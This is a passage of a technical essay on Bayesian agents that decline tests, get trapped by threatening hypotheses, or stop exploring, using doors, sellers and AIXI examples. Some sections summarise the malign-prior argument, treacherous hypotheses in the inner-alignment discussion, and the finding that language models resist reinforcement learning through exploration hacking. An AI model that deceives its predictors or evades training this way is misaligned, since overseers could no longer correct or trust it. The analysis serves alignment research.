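| 1 day | 62.5% | 94.3% | 99.4% |
| 10 days | 20.4% | 63.5% | 94.4% |
| 100 days | 14.3% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| Forever | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

A patient agent should try the right-hand door even if it is 90 per cent sure of losing a day, because a success would benefit it for years. An impatient agent gives so little weight to the distant future that losing 100 days is as bad for it as losing every day from now on.

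But patience can also be a reason to put off a test that passes the rule. The rule compares testing now only with never testing, so it leaves out the option of waiting for a safer source of evidence, which may turn up later. Suppose the probability of a permanent pit is 0.10, so the test is worth 0.63, and the guide will arrive in n days. Waiting at the left door for the guide's answer is worth 0.60 + 0.09γⁿ, which is more than 0.63 when γⁿ > 1/3. With γ = 0.9 the agent should wait up to 10 days for the guide, and with γ = 0.99 up to 109 days.

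Scientists face a similar choice when a quick test would use up their only sample and so rule out a more conclusive analysis later. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) gives this as a case in which refusing evidence now is the responsible way to pursue the truth.

### Stones and ropes

An agent can often test for a danger without walking into it. Suppose the agent can open the right door a crack, drop a stone through it and listen. If there is a pit, the agent hears the stone fall with probability d; if there isn't, it hears nothing. With d = 0.5, silence lowers the probability of a pit from 15 per cent to 8.1 per cent, well below the limit, and the agent goes through. This test raises the agent's expected value from 0.60 to 0.64.

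More generally, if the agent goes through after silence, it gains 0.09d − 0.005 compared with staying, which is positive whenever d is above 5.6 per cent. Even a test that misses a real pit 94 times out of 100 is therefore enough to change the decision, because the agent was already so close to the limit.

If the agent ties a rope around its waist that pulls it out of a pit with probability d, it gains the same 0.09d − 0.005 as it does with the stone, as long as neither costs anything. The stone keeps the agent from entering some pits, while the rope gets it out of some after it has fallen in.

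An agent with a stronger fear of the pit needs to drop more stones before it will try the door. The agent in the original two-door example put the odds of a pit at 7 to 3. Once it has learned that the left door gives a reward on 80 per cent of days, it should try the right door, which would give one every day if there were no pit, only if those odds fall below 1 to 4. If each stone has an independent 50 per cent chance of making a sound in a real pit, each silence halves the odds, so four silences are enough. The option to drop four stones is worth 0.025 to this agent. A single stone is worth nothing, because the agent would stay with the left door even after a silence. If it judged each stone separately, it would give up no reward to drop the first and so would never drop all four.

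Independence is essential here. If some pits are so deep that no stone makes a sound, repeated silence rules out the other pits but doesn't change the odds of a deep pit against a safe door. Suppose deep pits account for 5 of the original 15 percentage points. However many stones the agent drops, the odds of a pit can't fall below 5 to 85. Those odds are low enough for this agent to go through, but they would be too high if L were 10.

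### Declining evidence that is free

Philosophers have described agents that would refuse even free information. Most of these agents depart from standard expected utility theory, and philosophers disagree about whether the agents are irrational or Good's theorem sets too strict a standard of rationality.

The best-known case is an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Lara Buchak's theory of risk starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(x) = x, the result is expected utility. If r(x) = x², an improvement with a probability of one half counts for only a quarter of its value. An agent with this second function should open the right door only if the probability of a pit is below 7.4 per cent, about half the limit for an agent that maximises expected utility.

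Campbell-Moore and Salow use a version of Maurice Allais's lotteries to show how such an agent avoids evidence. You hold one of 100 tickets. Option A pays $1,000 whichever ticket you hold. Option B pays nothing for ticket 1, $2,000 for tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 for the rest. With r(x) = x² and money as the measure of value, A is worth 1,000 and B about 990, so you prefer A. But if you learned that your ticket was between 1 and 11, B would be worth about 1,653 and you would switch. If your ticket is above 11, both options pay the same. Finding out which group your ticket is in therefore amounts to taking B, so you would rather not find out because you currently prefer A.

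The same thing can happen at the doors. Suppose the chance of a pit is still 15 per cent, and the chance of hearing the stone if there is a pit is 56 per cent. If it hears nothing, Buchak's agent values the right door at 0.603 and goes through. But before dropping the stone, it values the plan of listening and then choosing at 0.596. It therefore does not drop the stone, though an ordinary agent would expect to gain 0.045 by dropping it.

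Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) explains such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence, here a silence that leads the agent into a real pit. For an expected-utility maximiser, the benefits of accurate evidence always make up for that risk, but a more cautious agent may find them insufficient. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have argued that only expected-utility maximisers are rational, but Buchak rejects their arguments in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Campbell-Moore and Salow show that the problem remains even if the agent cares only about accurate beliefs, and they leave open whether this counts against Buchak's theory or against the duty to gather evidence.

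One reply is that the agent could listen to the stone and stay at the left door anyway. Ye argues in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that more evidence always makes more plans available, including the plan to ignore it. A *resolute* agent, one that reliably follows the plan that looked best in advance, therefore never has a reason to refuse free evidence. This preserves a version of Good's principle, but it requires the agent to stay at the left door after a silence even though it now prefers the right one. Agents that refuse evidence do so because they expect to act on their later preferences.

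Agents without exact probabilities can have the same problem. In an example from Bradley and Steele, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and you can bet on a marble drawn from it, winning 3 if it is black and losing 1 if it is white. The chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1. But if you learn which urn the coin picked, the chance of black could, for all you know, be anything from 0 to 1. If you choose by the worst case, you now refuse the bet and get 0. You would therefore pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

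Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld had described this kind of payment in 2008. Bradley and Steele agree that being required to make it would be irrational, but they blame the worst-case rule for the requirement. They prefer a rule that excludes an option only when some other option is better under every probability the agent considers possible. They prove that this rule never requires the agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits the agent to do so.

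Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also found a problem with probabilities that are only *finitely additive*, meaning that they add up correctly over finitely many possibilities but perhaps not over infinitely many. Suppose two people each choose a positive whole number, and you consider every number equally likely. Each number must then have probability 0, although some number is certain to come up. By symmetry, you give the second number a probability of one half of being larger. But whatever the first number turns out to be, all but finitely many numbers are larger, so seeing it would make you certain that the second is larger. You would then pay 0.90 for a bet that pays 1 if the second is larger. You now expect that bet to lose you 0.40, so you would rather not look at the first number. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) therefore includes countable additivity, which rules out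 such probabilities, among the conditions of Good's theorem.

A test can also do harm because its evidence is misleading. Ye describes a clock with one hand and four unmarked positions. A glance from a distance narrows the hand's location to its true position and the two next to it, but you can't tell exactly which positions remain open. If the hand is at 1, you are left with 4, 1 and 2, and become two-thirds confident that the number is even. Wherever the hand is, a glance makes you favour the wrong answer about whether its number is odd or even. If you would bet on that answer, you are better off not looking.

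An agent's own choice can be evidence too. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. *Evidential decision theory* judges an action by how good it would be to learn that you had taken it, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Skyrms supposes that you can look inside first, and that the predictor is just as reliable about people who look. After looking, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, which is a sign that the closed box is empty, so a follower of evidential decision theory refuses to look.

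None of this gives an agent a reason to refuse the guide's answer about the pit. An agent that hears the answer gets 0.60 if there is a pit and 0.70 if there isn't. Without the answer it gets 0.60 either way, so even an agent that considers only the worst case loses nothing by asking.

### Why the dogmatic agent has no safe test

The dogmatic prior leaves its agent no safe way to find out whether hell exists. Nothing the agent sees while obeying the prescribed policy π is evidence either way. Even a message that hell does not exist would be no evidence, since the agent would be just as likely to receive it if hell did exist. A small preliminary test doesn't help if π doesn't call for it, because any departure from π leads to hell. The agent also can't plan to reverse a bad outcome, since hell lasts forever by definition.

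The only test left is to disobey. If hell has a probability of 10/11, as in the earlier example, the inequality with u = 1 and L = 0 allows disobedience only when obeying is worth less than 1/11. This is the limit from Leike and Hutter's proof, so their agent makes the same calculation as the agent at the doors.

The agent would still value a truthful answer about whether hell exists. If obeying is worth 0.3 and the best alternative would be worth 0.5 without hell, that answer would be worth 0.2/11, or about 0.018. Safe tests can overcome an ordinary fear even if it starts out much stronger. If the odds were a million to one in favour of a pit, 23 silent stones would bring them below 1 to 6, provided each stone had an independent 50 per cent chance of revealing the pit if it existed. The dogmatic prior puts the odds of hell at only 10 to 1, but those odds don't change while the agent obeys.

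## A hypothesis that protects itself by forbidding the test

The punishing environment in the dogmatic prior is an example of a *threatening hypothesis*, one that agrees with the evidence while the agent follows some policy and predicts disaster if the agent departs from that policy. Leike and Hutter designed theirs, but a universal prior gives some weight to every computable threat, including whichever one a clever enemy of the agent would have picked. A false threat's probability isn't expected to rise relative to that of the true hypothesis, but its initial probability can be enough to cause a great deal of harm.

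### Why a false hypothesis can't expect to gain

Suppose again that the left door gives a reward on 80 per cent of days, and that a rival hypothesis puts the rate at 40 per cent. Each reward halves the rival's odds relative to the truth, and each blank triples them. The average multiplier is therefore 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 3 = 1. The rival's odds usually fall over time, but rare runs of blanks raise them enough to keep their average constant.

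The same is true of any other rival. If an outcome has true probability p and probability r under the rival, observing it multiplies the rival's odds by r/p. The average of these multipliers, weighted by p, is the sum of the rival's probabilities for the outcomes that can happen. That sum is 1, or less if the rival assigns some probability to outcomes that never happen. The odds are therefore a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value.

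Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* for observations that depend on an input, which may itself depend on past data in any way. The agent's action can be that input. The average multiplier would be at most 1 even if an enemy chose every action, because the truth still determines the probabilities of what follows each action.

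A theorem from 1939, now called Ville's inequality, limits the chance that a nonnegative supermartingale ever rises far above its starting value. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains it in terms of betting. Suppose a gambler starts with $1, bets at fair odds and can't go into debt. The chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10 per cent, because otherwise the gambler could expect a profit by stopping at $10. In the same way, a false hypothesis that starts with odds of 1 to 100 against the truth has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 1 to 10, and at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching even odds. These limits hold forever, however long the hypothesis goes without a mistake.

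Some rivals do reach the limit. If the next observation is in fact a random digit, a rival that predicts a 7 has a 10 per cent chance of multiplying its odds against the truth by ten and a 90 per cent chance of being ruled out. If there is one such rival for each digit, one of the ten is certain to gain tenfold. But the other nine are ruled out, so if all ten started with equal weights, their combined odds against the truth stay the same.

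*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) limits how far all the threats in the mixture together can reduce the weight of the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. In the original two-door example, the truth began with a weight of 0.15, so setting δ to 0.05 gives at least a 95 per cent chance that its weight never falls below 0.0075.

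### A small threat with an unlimited cost

A threat can keep reducing an agent's reward without gaining any weight. Suppose that staying with the present policy is worth s and that the alternative is really worth u. Under a threat of weight q, staying is still worth s, but the alternative leads to a reward of 0 forever. If the rest of the weight is on the true hypothesis, the agent values the alternative at (1 − q)u and stays as long as s is greater. It therefore loses less than qu at each step by staying. But staying provides no evidence against the threat, so the agent can go on losing nearly that much forever.

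If q = 0.01 and the alternative is worth 1 a day, an agent that earns slightly more than 0.99 a day will stay where it is. It loses almost 10 over 1,000 days and almost 1,000 over 100,000 days. By contrast, the passive bound from the first section limits the total error of its predictions over the whole future to ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats.

| Weight of the threat | Greatest loss per day | Greatest loss over 1,000 days | Bound on total prediction error |
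|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.69 nats |
| 10/11 | 0.91 | 909 | 2.4 nats |

The last row shows the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1. While the agent stays, its actual prediction error is zero in every row, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything it sees.

The limit of qu per step depends on rewards being bounded. By the inequality for risky tests, as the threatened disaster gets worse, the weight the agent must give the threat to stay where it is shrinks towards zero.

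A universal prior makes this worse, because short programs can describe huge losses. Changing 10^10 to 10^100 in a program takes one more character. If each character takes eight bits, the change divides the threat's weight by 256 but multiplies the threatened loss by 10^90. With unlimited losses, the agent's decisions would depend on the largest threats in the mixture, and its expected values might not converge. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 avoids this.

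Even with bounded rewards, a small threat can have a large effect if the agent is more cautious than expected value requires. Bengio and colleagues studied guardrails that block an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts too high a chance of harm. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier hypotheses. They tested this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if it pays out too much. The guardrail seldom blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent, but when α was close to 0 it blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little.

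This guardrail's guarantee holds only if α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The experiment had 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so α would have to be below about 0.00005 for δ = 0.05. At that level the guardrail is extremely cautious. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and the paper gives no bound on how much this would hamper the agent.

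### Agreeing with everything the agent sees

A threatening hypothesis affects which data the agent collects, and therefore which hypotheses the data can correct. The simplest way for it to survive is to make the same predictions as the true environment for the actions the agent actually takes. The dogmatic prior's punishing environment similarly makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the prescribed policy.

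A hypothesis that forbids its own test survives more easily in an agent than in a predictor. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help when its plausible hypotheses disagree. The discussion beneath it considers "treacherous" hypotheses, which predict well until a well-chosen moment and then make a harmful false prediction. In an imitator, each is expected to err only once, because the demonstrator's behaviour would then show it to be false. One participant notes that in reinforcement learning, a treacherous hypothesis can err repeatedly as long as its false predictions concern actions the agent doesn't take.

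### Replacing one threat with the next

Some threats apply only at a particular time, and another can replace them when that time passes. A commenter in the same discussion describes a hard case for the imitator, with N equally likely hypotheses and N decisions. At each decision, a different hypothesis predicts that the action favoured by all the others would be catastrophic. Only one of these predictions is true, but the learner can't tell which, so it has to ask the demonstrator every time. With 1,000 hypotheses it needs 1,000 answers, whereas a predictor with the same prior would make at most about ten mistakes on a deterministic sequence.

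Another commenter sketches a method that does better when the threats have little combined weight. Let ε be an upper limit on that combined weight and δ a lower limit on the weight of the truth. At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once only about ε is left, a question may eliminate just one hypothesis, but at most ε/δ threats can weigh δ or more. The method therefore needs roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or about 107 when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001.

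Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent has no one to ask, and staying with the left door is worth 0.5 a day while the right door is really worth 1. For each day, the agent gives some weight to a separate hypothesis that the right door leads to a permanent pit if opened on that day but is safe on every other day. With γ = 0.99, the agent would lose a discounted total of 100 by falling into the pit and 0.5 by waiting a day. It therefore waits only if today's hypothesis has a weight above 0.005. The weights sum to at most 1, so these hypotheses can keep the agent from the right door for fewer than 200 days.

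With γ = 0.999, the limit is 2,000 days. A patient agent loses more to such a series because it will wait a day to avoid even a very small risk to its future. The total loss is still finite for any fixed γ. A hypothesis that the right door *always* leads to a pit would need a weight of at least 0.5 to keep this agent away from it, but it could do so forever.

### Steering an agent that has no true hypothesis

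The supermartingale bound requires the truth to be one of the agent's hypotheses. If it isn't, one false hypothesis can gain probability relative to another, and the agent's own choices can determine which one gains.

Suppose the left door really gives a reward on 50 per cent of days and the right door on 80 per cent. The agent considers only two hypotheses, both wrong. Under the fearful one, the left door gives a reward on 50 per cent of days and the right door leads to a pit. Under the bold one, the left door gives a reward on 30 per cent of days and the right door on 80 per cent. If the agent gives the fearful hypothesis a probability of 0.6, it values the left door at 0.42 or more and the right door at only 0.32, so it begins with the left.

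Only the fearful hypothesis gives the correct probability of a reward at the left door. Each reward there multiplies the odds in its favour by 5/3, and each blank multiplies them by 5/7. After 50 rewards and 50 blanks, the odds of a pit have risen from 3:2 to about 9,000:1. These results carry no information about the right door, but each of the agent's hypotheses covers both doors, so the agent treats evidence about the left door as evidence about the right. If the agent had started with the right door, the first reward would have ruled out the pit.

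Economists have studied learners like this one. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) considers a learner who uses one model of the world until another explains the data better. A wrong model can survive if it leads the learner to take actions whose results it predicts almost perfectly, because the learner has no reason to switch. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), a learner who considers only wrong models can keep wrong beliefs that depend on the learner's own actions, even if the learner never stops experimenting.

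Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that language models can resist some reinforcement learning through what they choose to explore.

### The malign prior argument

The threats described so far could arise from the prior by accident. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a universal prior also contains hypotheses in which intelligent beings make false predictions on purpose. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The Solomonoff prior is the universal prior for predicting sequences.

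Some very short programs simulate universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules take about 4 bytes in the most compact programming language Xu mentions. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take another 8 bytes, and a rule for reading the program's output from one cell about 2. Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes to allow for error.

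If intelligent beings evolve in such a universe, they may work out that its output contributes to the predictions of anyone who uses a universal prior. They could simulate other worlds, send out correct predictions for a long time, and then send a false one when it would sway an important decision in their favour. The program would only have to run their universe and would contain no instruction to deceive anyone.

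This program competes with a program for the truth, which is not necessarily simpler. A program that simulates the real universe must also specify where in that universe the observations come from. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth points out that they might have come from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud. Picking out a sensor attached to a predictor takes extra bits. Beings who want to influence decisions would simulate only places where someone makes decisions, so their program implies much of that information without specifying it separately.

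Xu similarly argues that, when choosing which predictors to target, the beings can ignore worlds that don't use a universal prior, or that use a programming language in which the beings' own universe is hard to describe. Xu guesses that this leaves between one world in a million and one in a billion, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand matters enough to be worth influencing. Concentrating on these cases would give the beings an advantage of a factor of a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits of program length.

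The supermartingale bound doesn't refute this argument, because it only prevents the malign hypothesis from gaining weight relative to the truth. If the hypothesis starts with more weight, it can keep that advantage by predicting correctly. A false prediction about the next observation would reduce its weight as soon as the observation came in, but as a commenter on Wyeth's post notes, it would lose no weight for a false prediction about an action the agent never takes.

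The beings might also renew their threats. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, suggests that they could stop each simulation once the moment for interfering had passed and use the computing power for a new one. The predictor would then never become sure that it was outside a simulation. Wyeth replies that the hypothesis must also specify the moment of interference. Fewer than 2^20 moments, or about a million, have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes, and the fear should eventually fade. But this could take many years, and the fear might return around important events.

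Wyeth lists several other conditions. Life has to evolve early in the simpler universe, because a very late date may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power and have to care about what happens in other universes. The predictor has to be able to reason about them, at least roughly. Wyeth came to think the argument has some force, but guesses the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

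*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the separate objection that the universal prior is incomputable, so nobody inside a computable universe can run it or exactly simulate someone who does. A reply in the same discussion is that the beings only need to predict more efficiently than the predictor they hope to influence, and that problems commonly have many algorithms of very different efficiency.

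One of Wyeth's commenters suggests roughly that an agent could refuse to give in to such threats, which would leave the simulators with no reason to make them. As another points out in reply, the agent has to rely on its beliefs about its situation to choose anything, and those beliefs come from the prior. From the agent's point of view, malign hypotheses are "just beliefs about the way the world is".

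### Does complexity make threats negligible?

A hypothesis that adds a threat to the true environment has a longer description than the true environment alone, so it starts with less prior weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, 20 extra bits limit the loss to about a millionth of the attainable value at each step. The loss may continue forever, but few people would worry about one so small.

Xu considers the same objection to malign predictors, that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then turns malign should be more complicated than one that stays correct. Xu replies that this is true only if the program explicitly includes the change. If the change results from the plans of simulated beings, it adds nothing to the program's length.

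Participants in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* disagree about whether that reply works. One argues that a treacherous model has to compute the truth before it can decide when to lie, so the part that computes the truth should be a simpler model on its own. Another answers that a part of a program can be longer than the shortest description of the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. The first replies that whatever method finds the short program should also be available to an honest model.

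Small differences in length have a large effect on prior weight. If the models were a trillion bits long, the second participant would not be surprised if the honest one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Those extra bits would lengthen the model by only one part in ten billion, but they would divide its prior weight by 2^100. The complexity objection therefore works well against threats that someone has added to a true description of the world. For threats that arise inside a simpler world, the objection depends on comparing the lengths of the shortest programs, which no general method can compute.

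### Do promises offset threats?

For every program that punishes an action, there may be an equally short one that rewards it. Xu considers a related objection, that simulated civilisations would want different things, so their influences would cancel out. Xu replies that prior weight falls exponentially with program length, so one simple universe might have most of the influence over a given decision. Even a hundred equally influential civilisations could avoid cancelling each other out if each had a 1 per cent probability of interfering.

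How well a promise offsets a threat also depends on the value u that the agent would otherwise expect from the untried action. A small weight q on the threat of reward 0 forever lowers the action's value by about qu, while a small weight r on the promise of reward 1 forever raises it by about r(1 − u). Equal weights cancel if u = 0.5, but if u = 0.9 the promise needs nine times the weight of the threat. Because rewards are bounded, a promise can add less value to an action that already looks good than to one that looks bad.

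Opposite threats can also start out equal and become unequal. Suppose one hypothesis predicts a pit behind the right door, and another with the same weight predicts that the left door will become a pit tomorrow unless the agent leaves it today. If the agent stays with the left door and nothing happens, the second hypothesis is ruled out and the first keeps all its weight. Staying therefore lets the agent rule out threats against staying, but not threats against leaving. A commenter on Wyeth's post similarly observes that threats may remain credible longer than promises because a threat may be carried out only after an action the agent never takes.

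A promise about the right door does not disappear in this way, because the agent never tests it while staying with the left door. If the promise has enough weight, the agent will open the right door, and a single reward there will refute the threat of a pit, even if the promise is also false.

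## A seller who experiments and never learns the demand curve

A seller who tries a higher price usually risks only a few lost sales. Yet even a seller who has a reasonable prior and takes full account of what they could learn from each trial can stop experimenting and charge the wrong price forever. Because lost sales cost money, Good's theorem about free evidence does not apply, and at some point another trial is no longer worth its cost.

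### Giving up on the better price

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a seller's possible prices as the arms of a bandit problem. The seller picks from a finite list of prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each, and maximises expected discounted revenue. Rothschild proved that, in general, such a seller is not certain to ever learn the true demand curve.

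Suppose a seller can charge $5 or $10 and knows that 60 per cent of customers buy at $5, for an average of $3 per customer. At $10, either 20 or 40 per cent buy, for an average of $2 or $4, and the seller considers the two rates equally likely. The seller therefore expects $3 per customer at either price, but can learn more about demand only by charging $10, and so starts with that price.

Even if the true rate is 40 per cent, nine customers in a row may refuse to pay $10. Each refusal multiplies the odds in favour of that rate by 0.6/0.8, or 3/4, so after nine the odds are about 1 to 13, a probability of 7 per cent. Charging the next customer $10 would bring in $2.14 on average, $0.86 less than charging $5. At best, that customer's response would settle the question, and with probability 0.07 the shop would then gain an average of $1 from every later customer. With γ = 0.9, all later customers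 together count for nine times as much as the present one, so the information is worth at most 0.07 × 9 = $0.63. This is less than the $0.86 the shop would give up, so it goes back to $5. Sales at $5 carry no information about $10, so its estimate never changes again, and it loses an average of $1 per customer from then on.

The chance of nine refusals in a row is 0.6⁹, or about 1 per cent, and other unlucky runs add to the chance of giving up. With γ = 0.99, it takes 17 refusals in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 6,000. A more patient seller is less likely to make this mistake, but for any γ below 1 some finite run of bad luck is enough. Two identical shops with identical customers can therefore end up charging different prices.

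### A price that teaches nothing

A seller who can choose any price in a range can run much smaller experiments, but McLennan showed in 1984 that learning can still stop. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives a similar example with two possible demand curves. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is about 0.78 under the first and 1.33 under the second. The curves cross at a price of 1, where half of customers buy in either case.

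A seller who gives the second curve a probability of 2/3 expects an average demand of 1 − 0.5p. A price of 1 then maximises expected revenue from the next customer. Both curves give the same expected demand at that price, so sales don't change the seller's beliefs and the price stays at 1. The seller earns an average of 0.50 per customer, while the best price would earn 0.54 or 0.53, depending on which curve is true. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who considers only the next customer's revenue can also converge to this price after starting at a different one.

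A seller who values information could charge 1.10 instead. This costs 0.005 per customer, and predicted sales are then 41 per cent of customers under one demand curve and 47 per cent under the other. Charging 1.01 costs a hundredth as much per customer, but the predictions differ by only 0.6 of a percentage point, so the seller needs about a hundred times as many customers to learn the same amount, and the total cost is about the same. McLennan proved that for some pairs of demand curves, a seller who discounts the future has a positive chance of converging to the uninformative price, even when experimenting optimally.

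Later work generalized the problem. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, showed that under broad conditions an optimal learner's beliefs converge, though not always to the truth. Learning everything is optimal in only some of their cases. Kiefer and Nyarko (1989), in *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning*, proved that beliefs and actions both converge when outcomes depend linearly on actions. Such learners therefore normally settle on some belief, but it is harder to determine how often that belief is false.

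### One failure too many

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early and later has to stop. A safe action always gives a reward of ½. A second action gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i on. The agent assigns probability ½ to the second action always giving 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The probabilities for the starting steps (¼, 1/12, 1/24, ...) add up to the other ½. The discount factor is 0.9.

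Always choosing the safe action is worth 0.5. Suppose the agent instead tries the second action once, at step 0, and returns to the safe one if it gets nothing. With probability ¼ it gets a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise it gets nothing at step 0, and the remaining steps are worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore.

Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later starting steps had a combined prior probability of 1/204, so the agent now assigns probability 102/103 to the action never paying. Even if another trial were certain to succeed whenever the action will ever pay, it would be worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, at any later time. This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the second action in fact starts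 paying at step 101, the agent loses ½ at every step from then on.

Waiting doesn't help the agent. A trial a million steps later is more likely to come after the starting step, if there is one, but the bound already accounts for that. A failure much earlier than step 100 would also have been enough, because the same bound is below 0.5 after a failure at step 9 or later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent stops after a failure at step 99 or later.

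The agent would lose at most ½ for one step by trying the untried action, and it initially gave that action an even chance of eventually producing a reward. AIXI stops exploring in Orseau's theorem for much the same reason.

### Learning a slope from one's own choices

These sellers and agents are unlucky, or choose among a few discrete hypotheses. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a learner for whom failure is almost certain. In each period the learner chooses a number x from an interval and observes

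y = α + βx + noise,

where the noise has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner knows that this is the right form, starts with a normal prior over the intercept α and the slope β, and updates by Bayes' rule. The prior rules nothing out.

In the advertising example, x is how far a firm moves its campaign effort above or below a neutral level, and y is sales. The intercept is the firm's baseline sales, and the slope β is the return to advertising. Moving effort by x costs x²/2, so a firm that knew β would choose x = β. A firm that looks only one period ahead chooses x = b, its current estimate of β.

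In this example, the true baseline and the true return are both 1, and a is the firm's estimate of the baseline. The middle row of the table shows the true values, and the other two rows show mistaken beliefs that the firm's own data would never contradict.

| Believed return b | Believed baseline a | Effort x | Sales the firm expects | Actual average sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.375 |
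| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.375 |

Each row is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, a concept that Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced for learners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. It consists of an action that is optimal given a belief, and a belief that gives weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the data the action produces. These hypotheses have the smallest relative entropy between the true distribution of outcomes and the one they predict. If one of the hypotheses is true, as it is here, the best-fitting ones predict the results of the chosen action exactly but may be wrong about every other action. In the example, every belief on the curve a = 1 + b − b² with b inside the permitted range is an equilibrium belief.

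The existence of these equilibria doesn't prove that a learner ends up in one. The firm in the first row isn't certain of its estimates, so each period's noise slightly changes b and therefore x. With enough repetition, data from two different values of x can separate the intercept from the slope, so these small changes might add up and eventually reveal the true demand curve.

### Why the changes in effort fade

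The more x has varied, the more the firm knows about the slope. Let V be the slope precision, 1 divided by the variance of the firm's belief about β. Let D be the gap between the firm's next x and the average of its past ones, counting the prior as earlier data. When the firm already has plenty of data, each period raises V by about D², so halving the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the increase from 0.01 to 0.0025. If V is 4, the firm needs about 1,200 periods with gaps of 0.1 to halve the standard deviation of its belief about the slope. If x equals the past average, the firm attributes any surprise entirely to the baseline and learns nothing about the slope.

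For a given shock, the slope estimate b also moves further when the gap D is larger. Near an equilibrium, a shock ε changes b by about εD/V. The firm sets x = b, so its next x changes by the same amount, while the average of past choices hardly moves. The next gap is therefore about (1 + ε/V) times the present one.

This multiplier is 1 on average, but repeated multiplication tends to shrink the gap. If V = 4, a shock of +1 multiplies the gap by 1.25 and a shock of −1 multiplies it by 0.75, so one of each leaves 1.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.94 of the original gap. Once the gap is small, the seller learns little about the slope from the data, so b hardly moves and the next gap is small too.

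The shrinkage gets weaker as V grows. With V = 100, one shock of each kind leaves 99.99 per cent of the gap. Gaps that shrink this slowly might add enough information to keep raising V, which would weaken the shrinkage further until the firm learned the slope. The main part of the proof rules this out. Kaji and colleagues show that V stays finite with probability 1 wherever the truth is *regular*.

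Suppose a rule chooses x from the learner's beliefs. In the main case, a parameter pair (α, β) is regular if the rule changes smoothly as beliefs approach certainty about that pair, and if it responds to revisions of the slope that leave the predicted outcome at the current x unchanged. For example, an advertiser at x = 1 might raise its estimate of the return by 0.1 and lower its estimate of the baseline by 0.1. It would still expect the same sales at x = 1, but it would now choose x = 1.1. A pair can also be regular because the chosen x stops changing. If the return is so high that the firm always spends up to a fixed cap, the firm can't learn anything about the slope from data at the cap.

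In the advertising example, every pair is regular unless the true return exactly equals one of the two limits on x, which has probability zero under the prior. The firm therefore ends up with a wrong estimate of the slope with probability 1, and it could work this out before starting.

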